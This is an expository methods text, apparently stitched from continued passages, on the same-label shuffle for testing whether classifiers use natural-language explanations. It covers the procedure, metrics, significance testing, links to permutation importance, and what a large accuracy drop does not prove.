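The version with three explanations hides the correct label only if the experimenter draws the replacements from all instances, whatever their correct labels. If all three came from entailment pairs, the explanation for entailment would usually be sensible, while the other two would argue for wrong labels and often be absurd. A classifier could then find the correct label by choosing the most sensible sentence. Kumar and Talukdar write that they used "a randomly selected explanation of the same label", which is compatible with either way of drawing replacements.

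The experimenter should also replace all three explanations. If only the explanation for the correct label came from another instance, the other two would still be about the dog and the toy, so the unrelated explanation would mark the correct label.

The version with one explanation suits most datasets, because annotators usually explain only the correct label. The other version needs a system that can produce an explanation supporting each label, including the wrong ones.

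### The procedure

For a trained classifier that reads an instance with one explanation, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the test set with the original explanations and save every prediction.
2. Group the instances by label.
3. Within each group, randomly permute the explanations, so that each instance receives one and each explanation appears once.
4. Find every instance that received its own explanation or one with identical wording. Swap its explanation with that of another random instance in the group, and repeat until none remain.
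5. Run the same classifier again without retraining it. Change nothing except the explanations, and score the predictions against the correct labels of the recipients.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random seeds.

If the system receives one explanation per label, the experimenter groups the test set's explanations by the label they explain (all the entailment explanations together, for example) and permutes each group separately.

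A permutation is better than drawing a donor independently for each instance, which would use some explanations several times and others not at all. With a permutation, the classifier receives the same explanations before and after the shuffle, and only their pairing with instances changes.

Self-matches matter mainly in small groups. In a random permutation of $n$ explanations, each has a $1/n$ chance of returning to its own instance, so on average one does, however large the group is. One self-match leaves a fifth of the instances unchanged in a group of five but has little effect in a group of 3,000.

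Duplicates can be a problem in large groups too. Many e-SNLI pairs depend on the fact that a woman is a person or a dog is an animal, and different annotators may have explained them in the same words. In ECQA, a set of human explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions, Kunz and colleagues found a notable number of uninformative explanations that only state that an answer is incorrect. If more than half of the explanations in a group have the same wording, no permutation can give every instance a different explanation, and the experimenter has to leave some instances out.

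A replacement explanation may happen to fit its new instance even when it is worded differently from the original. For example, "A dog is an animal" is a good explanation for any pair in which the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis calls it an animal. Reading a sample of the shuffled instances shows how often this happens. These matches make the shuffle drop smaller than it would be if no replacement fit its instance.

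Repeating the shuffle with new seeds shows how much the result depends on which donors are drawn, but not how much it would vary between training runs. Saving the pairings as well as the accuracy lets others inspect individual cases. *The Answer Is Not the State* computed each seed from the model, the test item and the seed used to generate the text, and stored it with the resulting permutation.

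### Which label to match

The e-SNLI annotators knew the correct label and argued for it, but a model that generates explanations may argue for a wrong one. The explanation-only classifier that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained on e-SNLI predicted the correct label from 97.67% of human explanations, but from only 89.11% of explanations generated by a model that saw just the premise and hypothesis. At least some of the difference probably comes from generated explanations that argue for the wrong label.

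If the experimenter matches generated explanations on the correct label, the shuffle can change their form as well as their content. An entailment pair with an entailment explanation may receive one that argues for contradiction, because the generator misjudged the donor. A pair whose own explanation argues for the wrong label may also receive one that argues for the right label, which may correct a wrong prediction. If 90% of the explanations argue for the correct label and the donors are random, about 9% of instances go from a right to a wrong argument and another 9% go from wrong to right. Many individual predictions might therefore change with little effect on overall accuracy.

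To keep form constant, the experimenter should match explanations on the label they argue for. This is easy with NILE, where each generator argues for one label. In other systems, people can judge the label, or an explanation-only classifier can predict it, though it will make some errors. Matching on the correct label as well is stricter, because it stops the shuffle from moving an absurd argument for contradiction from an entailment pair to a pair that really is a contradiction.

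### Matching length and topic

Explanations for the same label can still differ in ways that affect a classifier. If short sentences usually have short explanations, a long replacement may look unusual whatever its content. Grouping explanations by length as well as label reduces this problem.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested steps in the reasoning of open models that came after the model appeared, from its internal activity, to have settled on an answer. They replaced each step with text of the same length from a similar step in the reasoning for another question. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, while replacing text at other points in the same reasoning lowered it by about 2 points.

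Topic is harder to match. If a pair about surgeons receives an explanation about dogs, a classifier could detect the mismatch from the nouns alone. A donor on the same topic makes the test more demanding, but its explanation is more likely to fit the new instance by accident. Running the shuffle once with random donors and once with donors on the same topic would show how much of the drop depends on obvious mismatches.

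Some evidence that topic matters comes from a different kind of experiment, which changed the explanations in a prompt's worked examples. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that explanations from another domain consistently lowered performance, while random swaps within a domain had mixed effects. However, those explanations belonged to the examples, not to the question the model had to answer.

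### Small groups and multiple-choice questions

Natural language inference suits the shuffle because it has few labels and many instances. The e-SNLI training set has 549,357 instances and three labels, so each instance has well over 100,000 possible donors, and even a small test set would provide plenty.

In commonsense question answering, the answer to one question is rarely the answer to another. Wiegreffe and colleagues count 12,992 answer options in the five-option version of CoS-E, which has 9,741 training instances. If an experimenter groups the instances by the text of the correct answer, many will have no donor, meaning no other instance in the group to take an explanation from. An instance in a group of two has only one possible donor, so changing the random seed won't change its replacement. The experimenter has to exclude instances without donors, report how many there were, and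 calculate accuracy both before and after shuffling on the remaining instances.

Grouping by the position of the answer, A to E, gives five large groups, but the letter has no meaning of its own. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) includes two ECQA questions that illustrate this. One asks what you are waiting alongside in a reception area ("people"), and the other asks where adults use glue sticks ("office"). Both answers are fourth in their lists, so a shuffle by position could give the reception area question an explanation about using glue sticks in offices, which supports none of its options.

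This replacement removes both the content of the argument and surface cues to the answer. ECQA explanations usually name the correct answer, and a classifier can often succeed by looking for the option that the explanation mentions. Sun and colleagues also found that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option. When they trained a classifier on these explanations, it scored 97.79% on the test set, but only 76.33% when they rearranged the sentences within each test explanation. A classifier that chooses the first option mentioned would do badly after explanations are shuffled between instances, even though it doesn't use the argument.

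Kunz and colleagues presented ECQA without the letters. Their classifier receives one answer option with its explanation at a time and decides whether the explanation justifies or refutes that option. The system then chooses the option with the highest "justify" score. A shuffle could use "justify" and "refute" as its labels, which would give large groups. But the explanation's form would again reveal the correct answer, because an explanation that calls its option incorrect is still a refutation next to another wrong option.

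### Human and generated explanations give different tests

An experimenter can shuffle human explanations or explanations generated by a model, and the same classifier may react very differently to them. Kunz and colleagues did not run the shuffle, but their results show why the choice matters. Besides human explanations, they gave their BERT classifiers explanations from a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on the same data. These are the accuracies, in percent:

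| Explanations in training | Explanations in testing | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 33.8 | 89.8 |
| human | human | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| human | generated | 25.3 | 84.4 |
| human, then generated | generated | 46.0 | 86.6 |

On ECQA, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, the classifier trained on human explanations did extremely well when it received human explanations. When it received generated ones, it did worse than a classifier without explanations. On e-SNLI, it also did worse than the classifier without explanations when it received generated ones, but by much less.

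On ECQA, the generated explanations helped the classifier decide between "justify" and "refute" for individual options, but not choose the best of the five. The F1 score, which here reflects how well it made the individual decisions, was 0.514 with generated explanations and 0.378 without any.

Shuffling could reduce the accuracy of the classifier trained on human explanations from 94.5% to 20% or even lower when it is tested with human explanations. With generated explanations, its accuracy starts at 25.3% and could fall only about five points before reaching the level of guessing. That small drop could occur even if the classifier used the content of the generated explanations. They may already have misled it, in which case swapping one misleading explanation for another would do little further harm.

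The quality of the generated explanations supports this reading. When Kunz and colleagues rated samples from ECQA themselves, they judged that 49% of the human explanations gave valid reasoning for the label, compared with 28.5% of the generated ones. For e-SNLI, the figures were 77.2% and 67.0%.

Training a classifier on generated explanations makes it more robust to their flaws, as the last row of the table shows, but doesn't make the two tests equivalent. Sun and colleagues trained a T5 classifier on ECQA instances whose explanations were all generated. It scored 44.64% with generated explanations at test time and 93.37% with human ones.

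Human explanations are better for testing whether a classifier can use good content. They are less informative about a system in actual use, where nobody who already knows the correct label is available to write them. To test such a system, the experimenter should shuffle the explanations the system generates.

In either case, donors and recipients should have explanations from the same source. In ECQA, one of the generators that Kunz and colleagues trained used only 4,436 different words in its explanations, compared with 11,033 in the human ones. If an experimenter replaced human explanations with generated ones from other instances, the classifier might react to the smaller vocabulary or lower quality rather than to the mismatch with the instance.

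## Computing the drop and separating content from form

The shuffle drop is how much a classifier's accuracy falls after the shuffle. A drop near zero is hard to interpret on its own, because it can come from a classifier that ignores explanations or from one that relies only on them. Two further conditions help to distinguish these classifiers. One gives each instance an explanation for a different label, and the other leaves out either the explanation or the instance.

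### Accuracy under each condition

Take a test set of $n$ instances. Instance $i$ has an input $x_i$ (in natural language inference, the premise and hypothesis), a correct label $y_i$ and an explanation $e_i$. The trained classifier outputs a label $f(x, e)$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is again 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy with the original pairing is

$$A_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i, e_i) = y_i]$$

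The same-label shuffle gives instance $i$ the explanation of a donor $\pi(i)$ that has the same label, so $y_{\pi(i)} = y_i$. The shuffle drop $D$ is the resulting loss of accuracy:

$$A_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i, e_{\pi(i)}) = y_i], \qquad D = A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{same}}$$

The *different-label swap* uses a random donor $\sigma(i)$ with another label, so $y_{\sigma(i)} \neq y_i$:

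$$A_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i, e_{\sigma(i)}) = y_i]$$

The correct answer is still $y_i$, so a classifier that follows the new explanation gets the instance wrong. The experimenter should also count how often the prediction equals the donor's label, because low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifier followed the new explanation or the explanation merely disrupted its prediction.

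Erasure replaces the explanation or the instance with a blank, written $\varnothing$:

$$A_{\text{no expl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i, \varnothing) = y_i], \qquad A_{\text{no inst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(\varnothing, e_i) = y_i]$$

### Splitting the loss from an unrestricted shuffle

An experimenter could also ignore the labels and take donors from the whole test set. The resulting accuracy, $A_{\text{any}}$, is usually lower than $A_{\text{same}}$, because most replacements now argue for a wrong label as well as being about a different instance. The same-label shuffle makes it possible to separate these two effects:

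$$A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{any}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{same}})}_{\text{loss of the match}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{any}})}_{\text{loss of the label signal}}$$

The first term, the shuffle drop, is the part of the loss caused by separating each explanation from its own instance. The second term is the further loss caused by replacing explanations for the correct label with explanations for random labels.

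If there are three equally common labels, about a third of random donors have the same label as the recipient. On average, then,

$$A_{\text{any}} \approx \tfrac{1}{3} A_{\text{same}} + \tfrac{2}{3} A_{\text{diff}}$$

and the loss of the label signal is two thirds of $A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{diff}}$. An experimenter who has run the other two conditions can therefore skip the unrestricted shuffle. If some labels are much more common than others, the share of same-label donors varies from label to label, and it is simpler to run the unrestricted shuffle directly.

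The label signal includes content as well as form. "Dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time" suggests contradiction both through its wording and because it describes two activities that exclude each other. The same-label shuffle preserves both clues.

The split also measures the label signal only with explanations that don't fit their instances. An explanation about the right instance that supports a wrong label might mislead the classifier more. Swapping human explanations cannot produce such explanations, because annotators usually explain only the correct label.

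### Why complete dependence on the explanation gives a drop of zero

As the previous section showed, a same-label shuffle cannot change the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the explanation. The same is true of a classifier that also receives the instance but doesn't use it, because its prediction is a function $g(e)$ of the explanation alone and each explanation moves to an instance with the same correct label. The drop is exactly zero for every random seed and test set size, whether it is measured in accuracy, F1 or any other measure that depends only on how often each predicted label occurs with each correct label.

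Classifiers that come close to this extreme have small drops. Suppose that $f(x, e)$ differs from $g(e)$ on a share $\delta_0$ of the original pairs and a share $\delta_1$ of the shuffled pairs. Then $A_{\text{orig}}$ is within $\delta_0$ of the accuracy of $g$, and $A_{\text{same}}$ is within $\delta_1$ of it. The accuracy of $g$ is the same in both conditions, so

$$|D| \leq \delta_0 + \delta_1$$

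For example, if a classifier's prediction differs from the label implied by the explanation alone on 1% of the original pairs and 3% of the shuffled pairs, its drop can't exceed four percentage points. Yet the explanation alone accounts for at least 97% of its predictions in either condition.

A classifier that ignores explanations also has a drop of zero, because nothing it uses has changed. The drop therefore measures how sensitive a classifier's accuracy is to the match between each explanation and its instance, not how much the classifier depends on explanations.

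The drop reflects the use of an explanation's content only if the classifier relates that content to the instance. Suppose a classifier predicts contradiction from the meaning of the explanation that dogs cannot run and sit at once, without using the premise or the hypothesis. Its drop is zero, even though it has used the explanation's content.

This result holds when each instance has one explanation. In NILE, each instance has one explanation per label, and a classifier that chose among them by content alone could lose accuracy after the shuffle.

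### Four idealised classifiers

To see what each condition can reveal, consider four imaginary classifiers that work in different ways:

- The **instance-only** classifier ignores the explanation.
- The **form-only** classifier recognises the template of the explanation and outputs the label that goes with it.
- The **content-only** classifier works out the label from what the explanation claims, without consulting the instance.
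- The **matching** classifier checks whether the explanation fits the instance. If it does, the classifier outputs the label that the explanation supports. If not, it guesses.

Assume that the three labels are equally common, that every classifier is right 90% of the time with the original pairing, and that its errors fall evenly on the two wrong labels. Any classifier that lacks the information it needs guesses at random. The accuracies below, in percent, are constructed from these assumptions and do not come from an experiment:

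| Classifier | Original | Same-label shuffle | Different-label swap | Explanation erased | Instance erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| instance-only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 33.3 |
| form-only | 90 | 90 | 5 | 33.3 | 90 |
| content-only | 90 | 90 | 5 | 33.3 | 90 |
| matching | 90 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The 5% arises because the form-only and content-only classifiers now output the donor's label 90% of the time. The other 10% is split evenly between the two remaining labels, one of which is the recipient's correct label.

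Only the matching classifier loses accuracy in the same-label shuffle. The different-label swap and both kinds of erasure distinguish the instance-only classifier from the two that read only the explanation.

An unrestricted shuffle would be much less informative because it would reduce the form-only, content-only and matching classifiers to the same 33.3%, a loss of 56.7 points each. This loss would come entirely from the match between explanation and instance for the matching classifier, and entirely from the label signal for the other two.

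None of these conditions separates the form-only classifier from the content-only one, because both choose a label from the explanation alone and every condition either leaves the explanation's text intact or removes it. If the two classifiers give the same label to every explanation, no way of pairing explanations with instances can distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to edit the explanations, for example by changing what they claim while keeping their template.

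The size of the drop also depends on what a classifier does when it finds a mismatch. If the matching classifier fell back on the premise and hypothesis instead of guessing, and was right 80% of the time when it did, its accuracy after the same-label shuffle would be 80%. The drop would be 10 points instead of 56.7, even though the classifier checks explanations in the same way. A drop of 10 points therefore doesn't mean that the classifier checks only a few of its explanations.

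### Counting changed predictions

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change. It is therefore useful to report the share of predictions that differ after the same-label shuffle:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i, e_i) \neq f(x_i, e_{\pi(i)})]$$

Suppose that $b$ predictions go from right to wrong, $c$ go from wrong to right, and $w$ go from one wrong label to another. Then

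$$D = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad C = \frac{b + c + w}{n}$$

Predictions that the shuffle corrects offset those it spoils in the drop, but both kinds add to the share of changed predictions.

In the constructed example, the instance-only classifier changes none of its predictions. The form-only and content-only classifiers change 18.5% of theirs, even though their drop is also zero, because each of their mistakes comes from a particular explanation and moves with it to a new instance. With random donors, the old and new explanations both lead to the right label 81% of the time and to the same wrong label 0.5% of the time, so the prediction changes in the remaining 18.5% of cases. The matching classifier changes 66.7% of its predictions.

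Counting changed predictions can reveal a classifier that depends entirely on the explanation, but it works poorly when that classifier makes few mistakes. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 classifier on e-SNLI explanations alone, and it was right 97.67% of the time. In a same-label shuffle, its prediction can change only if the old or the new explanation leads to an error, so at most 4.7% of its predictions could change. Swapping in explanations from instances with a different label is far more revealing for such a classifier.

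*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) mentions an earlier measure by Datta and colleagues that follows the same idea. It captures how much permuting some of a model's inputs changes its predictions, whether or not the model becomes less accurate.

A language model that samples its answers may change some of them even when the explanation stays the same, so the experimenter should run the original pairing twice and report how many answers differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model because any difference between them must be noise.

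### A confidence interval for the drop

The following numbers are also constructed. Suppose that a classifier has an accuracy of 91% on 3,000 instances, and 88% after one same-label shuffle:

| | Right after shuffle | Wrong after shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Right before shuffle | 2,580 | 150 |
| Wrong before shuffle | 60 | 210 |

The drop is $(150 - 60)/3000$, or 3 percentage points. If 30 of the 210 instances that were wrong both times went from one wrong label to another, then $150 + 60 + 30 = 240$ predictions changed, or 8%.

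The same instances appear in both conditions, so the uncertainty should be calculated from the difference for each instance. Let $d_i$ be 1 if instance $i$ goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The drop is the average of the $d_i$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such an average for two models that answer the same questions, and the formula works equally well for one classifier under two conditions:

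$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - D)^2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b + c}{n} - D^2\right)}$$

The standard error of $D$ here is about 0.48 points, so the 95% confidence interval, $D \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$, is 2.1 to 3.9 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of instances would give a standard error of 0.79 points and a wider interval, about 1.5 to 4.5 points.

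Pairing matters most for small test sets. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level. A typical paired comparison needs a difference of 8 points, or 2 to 4 if the researcher also averages over many answers to each question.

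If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can make only the unpaired calculation. For the Independent version of NILE-NS, whose accuracy dropped 3.5 points on 9,842 pairs, this gives an interval of roughly 2.7 to 4.3 points. Kumar and Talukdar do not report how many predictions changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, which readers would need to calculate the paired interval.

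These formulas assume that instances are independent, and in SNLI they are not quite. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each photo caption, so several instances can have the same premise. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors for such data. These first add up the deviations within each group $g$ of related instances:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (d_i - D)\Big)^2}$$

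The adjustment can be large. Miller found that, for single accuracy scores of Anthropic models, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading-comprehension benchmark and by about three on another.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether the drop could plausibly be due to chance. It uses only the instances that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the shuffle had no overall effect on accuracy, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. The test statistic is

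$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

With $b = 150$ and $c = 60$, McNemar's statistic equals 38.6. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value at least this large would occur less than once in a billion times.

The usual approximation is less reliable when $b + c$ is small. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare classifiers, switches to another version, the *mid-p* test, when $b + c$ is below 20. This version takes the exact two-sided probability from the binomial distribution and subtracts the probability of the observed result:

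$$p_{\text{mid}} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} 0.5^{\,b+c} - \binom{b+c}{b} 0.5^{\,b+c}$$

Suppose 9 predictions go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The exact McNemar test gives $p = 0.065$ and the mid-p version gives $p = 0.039$, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against the exact version, which they consider overly conservative.

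The simple confidence interval has problems in small samples too. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, notes that its limits can fall outside the possible range and that it often contains the true value less frequently than it should. It is least useful when no prediction changes, because its width is then zero. If none of 200 predictions changed, the true rate of change could still easily be 1%.

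In a large test set, McNemar's test can detect a drop too small to matter. If 60 of 9,842 predictions went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, the result would be significant at the 5% level ($p \approx 0.03$), but the drop would be only 0.2 percentage points.

A drop can be non-significant because the test set is too small, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the drop is negligible. To show that it is, an experimenter should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes equivalence tests of this kind.

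### Variation between shuffles and sampling error

The drop would be somewhat different with other donors, and it would also be different with another test set. Repeating the shuffle reveals only the variation due to donors. To see how the two sources combine, let $V_{\text{donor}}$ be the variance of an instance's $d_i$ over different donors, averaged over instances. Let $V_{\text{inst}}$ be the variance between instances after averaging over all their possible donors. For the average drop over $K$ shuffles of the same test set, the standard error is approximately

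$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{inst}} + \frac{V_{\text{donor}}}{K}\right)}$$

Miller and Wang split the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second part.

In the constructed example with 3,000 instances, the total variance of $d_i$ is about 0.069. Suppose 0.045 of this comes from donors and 0.024 from instances. One shuffle then gives a standard error of 0.48 points, as before. Ten shuffles reduce it to 0.31, and further shuffles cannot bring it below 0.28.

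The results of those ten shuffles would have a standard deviation of about 0.39 points. Dividing by the square root of ten gives 0.12, which is a fair estimate of the standard error of the drop *on this test set*. For generalising to other instances of the same kind, 0.12 is much too small, and the correct standard error is 0.31. The experimenter can average $d_i$ over the ten shuffles for each instance and apply the paired formula to these averages. It would be a mistake to pool all 30,000 results as if they came from separate instances.

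With a language model, sampling the answers adds a third source of variation. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove it, because that changes the model's behaviour and can even make the scores vary more between questions. If the model has to answer immediately after the explanation, recording the probability it assigns to the correct label is better. The drop in that probability has no noise from sampled answers, and it can reveal a loss of confidence too small to change the answer.

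### Permutation importance

Statisticians used shuffling to study classifiers long before researchers applied it to written explanations. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced a well-known version, now called *permutation importance*, for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on a label. Breiman permuted the values of one input variable across instances that a tree had not trained on, then measured how much the forest's error rate rose. In one example, the forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues, and permuting the votes on a single issue tripled the error rate.

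A variable can matter by this measure even if it adds no information beyond the other variables. Breiman gives the example of two identical, informative variables. A forest uses both about equally often, so permuting either one raises the error, although a forest with only one of them would do just as well. Explanations and instances overlap in a similar way, because each often suffices to predict the label. The drop from shuffling explanations therefore does not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose if retrained without them.

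Fisher and colleagues generalise permutation importance to any prediction model and call it *model reliance*. It is the expected error after switching a variable between random instances, divided by the original error. They also allow the difference between the two errors instead of the ratio, which in terms of accuracy is $A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{any}}$.

The same choice exists for the same-label shuffle, and the ratio can give a different impression from the drop. With the Independent design, the error rate of NILE-NS rises from 8.4% to 11.9%, a ratio of 1.4, while the corresponding version of NILE has a ratio of 7.4. But a classifier whose accuracy drops by only one point, from 99% to 98%, has a ratio of 2, higher than that of NILE-NS. It is therefore safer to report the error rates themselves for classifiers that are nearly perfect with human explanations.

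Breiman used one random permutation, whereas Fisher and colleagues averaged over all possible pairs of different instances. In a same-label shuffle with 1,000 instances for each of three labels, averaging over all pairs would take almost three million predictions. Ten random shuffles approximate the same average with 30,000 predictions.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, point out that permuting a variable without restriction breaks both its link to the label and its link to the other inputs. A variable can then look important only because it is correlated with another that matters. They cite a hospital study in which complications after surgery seemed to go with higher mortality, but the association disappeared among patients who were equally ill.

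To remove this effect, Strobl and colleagues permute a variable only among instances that have similar values of the other relevant inputs. The same-label shuffle also permutes within groups, but it forms them by label. The table describes all three methods as they would apply to explanations:

| Method | Donors come from | Link that the permutation preserves | Assumption under which it would change nothing |
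|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (Breiman) | all instances | none | the explanation is unrelated to both the instance and the label |
| Conditional importance (Strobl and colleagues) | similar instances | explanation and instance | among similar instances, the explanation is unrelated to the label |
| Same-label shuffle | instances with the same label | explanation and label | among instances with the same label, the explanation is unrelated to the instance |

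The word "conditional" can therefore mislead. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, a letter on random forest terminology by the researchers who chose the name, acknowledges this risk and explains that the word refers to conditioning on the other predictors. Their method would be hard to apply to explanations, because few instances are similar enough for the same explanation to fit them all.

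*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes a test that is closer to the same-label shuffle. It permutes each input variable separately within each class to find out whether a classifier exploits the dependency between variables. *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2017) uses within-class permutation to find out which variables a classifier uses jointly. Its artificial dataset includes two variables that reveal the class only in combination. Two flexible kinds of classifier lost accuracy when the permutation separated these variables, but naive Bayes, which treats variables as independent within each class, did not.

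Henelius and colleagues train new classifiers on the permuted data and test them on intact data, which shows whether a type of classifier needs the combination to do well. In the shuffle, the classifier is already trained and only the test data are permuted, so the result describes that particular classifier. Fisher and colleagues stress that equally accurate models can rely on quite different information, as NILE and NILE-NS do.

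In real data, explanations are related to their instances because people or models wrote them for those instances. Shuffling tests whether breaking this relationship changes the classifier's accuracy, which can happen even if the classifier never compares the two texts. For example, a classifier might get the label right whenever the instance or the explanation is clear. If 10% of each are unclear, and the unclear explanations all belong to the unclear instances, accuracy is 90%. A same-label shuffle spreads the unclear explanations out, so both texts are unclear only about 1% of the time and accuracy rises to 99%. If unclear explanations never belonged to unclear instances before the shuffle, accuracy would instead fall from 100% to 99%. A drop of about a point, or a rise in accuracy, may therefore reflect how unclear instances and explanations were paired in the test set.

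## What a large drop does not prove

A drop as large as NILE's 56 to 60 points cannot plausibly come from an accidental pairing of unclear texts. It shows that the classifier's accuracy depends on some kind of match between the explanation and the instance. But that match may be very crude, or accuracy may fall because the shuffled inputs are unlike those the classifier was trained on. Even if the classifier uses the details of the explanations, that does not show that the model that wrote them is reliable.

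### Matching topics instead of following the reasoning

A classifier can reject most shuffled explanations just by noticing that they mention things absent from the instance. Suppose the premise is "A man and his dog are running on a beach" and the hypothesis is "An animal is running", which is an entailment. Here are three explanations it might receive (all illustrative):

| Source | Explanation |
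|---|---|
| the pair itself | A dog is an animal. |
| random donor | Sisters are women. |
| donor on the same topic | A man running on a beach is a person running outdoors. |

A classifier could check only whether an explanation is on topic, by looking for the explanation's nouns and verbs in the premise and hypothesis. If it found at least half of them, it would output the label that the explanation's form suggests, and otherwise it would guess. It would reject the sentence about sisters and accept the one about the man on the beach. A classifier that followed the reasoning would reject both, because neither explains why an animal is running.

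The accuracies below, in percent, are constructed like those for the idealised classifiers in the previous section. The assumptions are that explanations from random donors always fail the topic check, that those from same-topic donors always pass it, and that no replacement really fits its new instance.

| Classifier | Original | Random donors | Donors on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| topic-checking | 90 | 33.3 | 90 |
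| reasoning-following | 90 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The usual shuffle gives the same result for both classifiers, and only the matched donors separate them.

Some matched explanations will fit their new instance by accident, so a small drop with matched donors is ambiguous until someone has read a sample of the new pairings. A large drop is stronger evidence, but a stricter word check could still produce it, for example by rejecting an explanation because "person" and "outdoors" appear in neither sentence. Such a check would also reject many genuine explanations, since people often bring in outside knowledge. One e-SNLI annotator, explaining why someone holding a stick is not empty-handed, mentioned "using hands", which appears in neither sentence.

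NILE's extra training could have taught it a topic check. Kumar and Talukdar drew the mismatched explanations at random, so most of them would have been about something else entirely. The network could have satisfied this training by learning

$$l_x = m(p, h, t_x) \cdot g_x(p, h)$$

where $g_x(p, h)$ is a positive score that an ordinary inference classifier would give to label $x$, and $m$ is 1 if the explanation is on topic and 0 if it is not. All three of an instance's own explanations are on topic, so $m$ makes no difference and the network is as accurate as an ordinary classifier. After the shuffle, all three scores are zero and the network has to guess.

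NILE's accuracy also fell to about chance when its explanations were shuffled. There is no evidence that NILE works this way, but the published shuffle doesn't rule it out. If the swapped-in explanations came from instances on the same topic, a network that did work this way would keep most of its accuracy.

Language models that read a chain of reasoning may rely on an even simpler cue, the answer stated at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) left the reasoning steps intact and changed only the final sentence to state a wrong answer. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, solved 33% of 200 maths problems with the original reasoning. With the altered ending, it solved none and gave the stated wrong answer 47% of the time. This is a further reason to remove any stated answer from a donor's reasoning.

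### Training on the test

NILE was trained on the kind of mismatch that shuffling creates, so its large drop may show only that the training worked. Kumar and Talukdar concede this but argue that their design makes any remaining biases easy to find and fix, because one can alter the explanations, see how the predictions change, and train against any shortcut this reveals. They leave the search for further biases to future work.

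This is a good defence of the design, but it doesn't make the large drop more informative. Once researchers have trained a system against a particular probe, they can't learn much else from good results on that probe, so they need a new one each time. For NILE, the obvious next probe would be a shuffle with donors on the same topic, since the training contained few such pairs.

A large drop would be more convincing in a classifier that had never trained on mismatched pairs, because its training would not have taught it to respond that way. But such a classifier raises a different problem.

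### Unfamiliar pairs

A classifier trained only on explanations paired with their own instances might lose accuracy on mismatched pairs because they are a new kind of input, even if it doesn't normally check whether an explanation fits its instance.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) make a similar objection to permutation importance in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They argue that permuting a variable can be highly misleading when that variable is related to others. For example, if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy status, permuting pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men. The model was not trained on any pregnant men, so its predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

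*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows how this can make an irrelevant variable look important. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on simulated data in which the outcome depended only on $x_1$, while a second variable, $x_2$, was strongly correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect. Where there was plenty of data, the forests' predictions depended mostly on $x_1$. Permuting $x_2$ created combinations that the data lacked, such as a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. For these combinations, many trees based their predictions on examples that resembled the new point in only one of the two variables. The predictions therefore changed with $x_2$, and the permutation measure overstated its importance.

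When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, the networks disagreed much more about the unusual combinations than about ordinary ones.

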